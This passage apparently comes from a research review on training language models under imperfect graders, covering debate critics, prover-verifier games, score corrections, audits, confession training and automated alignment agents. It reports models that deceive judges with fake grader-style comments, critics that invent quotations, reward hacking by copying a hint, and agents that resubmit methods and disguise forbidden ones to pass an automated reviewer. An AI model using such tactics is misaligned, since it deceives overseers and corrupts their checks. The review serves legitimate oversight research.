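The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. It made a bigger difference later in training. With the judge alone, accuracy fell after its peak while the reward kept rising, but with the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without known answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so the critic is useful for holding its gains as well as for the two extra points.

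The model trained with the judge alone had learned to deceive it crudely, by adding comments to its solutions made to look like the judge's or critic's. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions had such comments. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in training, the model trained with the critic no longer added such comments, but it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem faulty.

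A critic rewarded for persuading the judge also learns to mislead. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely did, and it had begun to quibble about the wording of problems. When the researchers weakened the judge by reducing its reasoning, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge, but the solver began to use capital letters and accusations.

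In preliminary runs with no length limit, the critic won almost every time by writing long critiques that the judge found convincing. Kenton and colleagues therefore limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words, and they think critics will usually learn to fool the judge unless developers restrict them. However, a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error. They also report that a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues raised accuracy, but that its critic exploited the judge with spurious objections.

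A further test shows that detecting errors does not easily lead to better verdicts. When the researchers used known answers to train the critic to say whether a solution was right, it learned to do so accurately. When they instead rewarded it for convincing the judge of the truth, it improved only slowly. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely or too inconsistently for good arguments to be rewarded reliably. In the survey example, a critic might detect the wrong denominator and still fail to persuade a judge that has already accepted the report.

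### Making the work easier to check

Developers can also train the model itself to write so that its errors are easier to see. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family without this goal, rewarding it only for correct answers to school mathematics problems. Its accuracy rose, but contractors with 45 seconds per solution became slower and less accurate at judging its work, especially on problems it couldn't reliably solve. Late in training, some solutions with correct answers were almost unintelligible.

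This supports part of the selection claim, since the model's remaining errors became harder for people to judge. But the grader made no mistakes about the final answer, so the errors can't have persisted by misleading the grader. The reward didn't depend on whether the model's working was readable, so the model had no incentive to keep it that way.

As a remedy, the researchers trained two models against each other. A small verifier, often with about a thousandth of the larger model's computing power, learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The larger model earned rewards for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions in its helpful role and incorrect solutions in its sneaky role. After each round, the researchers retrained the verifier on the newest solutions, including incorrect ones that the previous version had accepted.

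Over the rounds, the helpful solutions became more accurate, and contractors judged them correctly more often. The sneaky solutions became harder for people to catch, although that finding comes from a pilot with design flaws. One translated a phrase into the wrong equation, an error much like dividing by the wrong total, and then solved that equation correctly.

The helpful model's solutions were readable, but it was less accurate than the model trained only for correct answers. The paper calls this loss a legibility tax. The researchers suggest that letting models reason in whatever way works best and then write a separate explanation for the reader might reduce it. The method also needs known answers to train the verifier, so it is hardest to use on the open-ended work where graders most need help.

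### Correcting a score that is known to be wrong

A developer who knows how often a grader errs can adjust the scores without improving the grader. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the adjustment. Let *a* be the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts and *b* the share of right outputs that it rejects. If the grader's errors are random, the corrected score is

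corrected score = (original score − a) / (1 − a − b)

For wrong denominators in the survey example, *a* is 0.80 and *b* is 0.05, so J, the bottom of the fraction, is 0.15. An accepted report then scores about 1.33 and a rejected one about −5.33. Correct reports average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

The correction works only on average, because it doesn't reveal which of the accepted reports are wrong. It enlarges the difference between right and wrong reports and the random variation by the same factor, so training with a low-J grader still needs many more examples. GRPO's rescaling would completely undo the correction, so Cai and colleagues had to bypass that step. For cases where *a* is unknown, they derived a second correction, which changes the weight of each training example and needs only *b*.

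When the researchers randomly accepted 10% of wrong answers and rejected 20% of right ones, both corrections brought results close to those from training on clean scores. Their test with a real grader dealt with the opposite problem from missed errors. Programs that check mathematics answers often reject right answers written in an unexpected form. The researchers had a small language model recheck some of the rejected answers, used the rechecks to estimate *b*, and applied the second correction. Across four models, average scores on six mathematics tests were 1.4 to 2.4 percentage points higher than after training on the original checker's scores.

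To estimate how many wrong outputs a grader accepts, someone has to recheck a sample of the accepted ones. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that nothing in the training record can replace this check. A grader could give the same scores whether all the reports it accepts are correct or some have the wrong denominator. Training would then go the same way and leave the same record in both cases, so no monitor that relies on that record alone could distinguish them, even if the record included more of the grader's verdicts.

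The researchers therefore add audits, which reveal whether an accepted output is really correct. Their method uses the audits to adjust each training step, to reduce the errors they reveal without slowing the rise in acceptance. They tested it by training Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the right final digits but the wrong earlier ones, so the model could pass by copying the hint.

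| Training | Correct on new prompts |
|---|---|
| No audits | 2.2% |
| Audits of a quarter of accepted answers | 95.2% |
| Audits of every accepted answer | 97.2% |

Without audits, the grader accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, nearly all of them wrong. Auditing a quarter of the answers worked almost as well as auditing all of them. Copying the hint was the same mistake on every prompt, so catching it on one task probably discouraged it on the others. Li, Pandey and Chen found that removing a grading error shared by many tasks had a similar advantage. A model that makes a different mistake in each report might need far more audits.

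If a developer audited a quarter of accepted reports and rejected the wrong ones, the pressure against wrong denominators would increase. The share of wrong reports that passed would fall from 80% to 60%, and J would rise from 0.15 to 0.35. The auditor would have to recompute the renewal rate from the raw data, which is slow for a person but easy for a program that knows which column to use. The theory assumes that audits are always right, but an auditor who shares the original rater's blind spots would catch few extra errors.

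### Rewarding models for admitting faults

Some errors matter less if the model reports them. In December 2025, OpenAI described training a version of GPT-5 to follow its answer with a confession that listed where it had failed to follow instructions. The reward for the confession depended only on its honesty and did not affect the reward for the answer, so hiding a shortcut in the confession earned no extra reward. The confessions often included faults that the answer had concealed, and training made them modestly more honest.

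This approach suits flaws that deployed models readily name when asked. It doesn't directly reward the model for avoiding those flaws, and the grader still has to judge whether a confession is complete. If neither the model nor the grader notices that a report divides by the wrong total, a confession that omits the error will look honest.

### Ten failures with tests, and others without

Another approach starts from failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 look for ways to mitigate such failures. For each of ten failures, five agents proposed ways to train a small open model, trained it for about 30 minutes and scored it on three to five tests. They repeated this for up to 48 hours and could see one another's results.

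Two of the ten failures are close to the errors that worry raters. One is hallucination, which here means making claims that a supplied text doesn't support. The other is concealing uncertainty, which means answering confidently instead of signalling what the model doesn't know. The best methods reduced all ten failures, which also included sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. For every failure, the top method also beat the untrained model on a test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models at least 1.8 times as large.

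The improvements were far from complete. In comparison runs on sycophancy, the agents with all their usual resources closed 23% to 29% of the gap to a perfect score. The researchers rejected any method that significantly lowered the model's scores for mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. That check would catch a model that had stopped answering, but it could miss a smaller loss of helpfulness. For example, a model can conceal its uncertainty less often by hedging more, including on questions it could have answered.

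It is much less clear whether failures that nobody measured also became rarer. The unseen tests covered new forms of the same ten failures, not new failures. When agents optimised for only one test of a failure, the result didn't generalise even to other tests of that failure. It is therefore doubtful that training a model to stay faithful to a text would also teach it to count the blanks in a spreadsheet.

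Unmeasured failures could also get worse. Chen and colleagues warn that fixing one failure can aggravate another and that their methods may harm abilities they didn't test. When they used Claude Sonnet 5 to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, they measured all ten failures together and rejected any method that made one significantly worse, but they couldn't do this for failures they had no test for.

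The agents also exploited weaknesses in the scoring. The researchers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. A few agents disguised a forbidden method so that the automated reviewer would approve it. None of this affected the methods the researchers reported, but it happened even on tasks with clear tests and close monitoring. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that on research tasks that are hard to supervise, both people and AI agents may miss systematic errors and be wrongly confident in the result.

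### How much of the improvement comes from incentives

The digit experiment is the clearest case of an error that depended on the reward. The same small model ended at 2% correct without audits and at 95% or more with them. It could do the task because the researchers had taught it both the right method and the shortcut beforehand. Because of this setup, the experiment can't show how many errors in an ordinary model are caused by the reward.

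Kenton and colleagues' mathematics results suggest a much smaller share. At its best, the model trained with the judge alone got 27.4% of new problems wrong, compared with 22.7% for the model trained on known answers. Removing the grader's mistakes about the answer therefore eliminated roughly one error in six. The remaining errors may be capability errors, although longer or different training might remove some of them. The errors that appeared after the peak are more likely to come from the reward, since the model had solved more problems earlier in the same run.

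Both comparisons share a weakness with Wen and colleagues' run on true correctness, because accurate scores can teach a model new abilities as well as draw out those it already has. This is less likely in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where the rules barred the agents from copying answers from a stronger model, training was short, and about three quarters of the methods used text that the small model had written itself. The models were probably already capable of much of the better behaviour, at least for failures such as sycophancy, where a model may know the right answer and abandon it.

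The critic in the debate experiment shares the solver's parameters, so it has no knowledge that the solver lacks. Some of the two-point gain from debate may therefore be a reduction in careless errors. But Kenton and colleagues suspect that the critic helped mainly by keeping the judge reliable for longer, which gave the model more time to learn mathematics. To separate these effects, researchers would need to record which mistakes the critic could identify before training, then check whether those disappeared faster than the rest.
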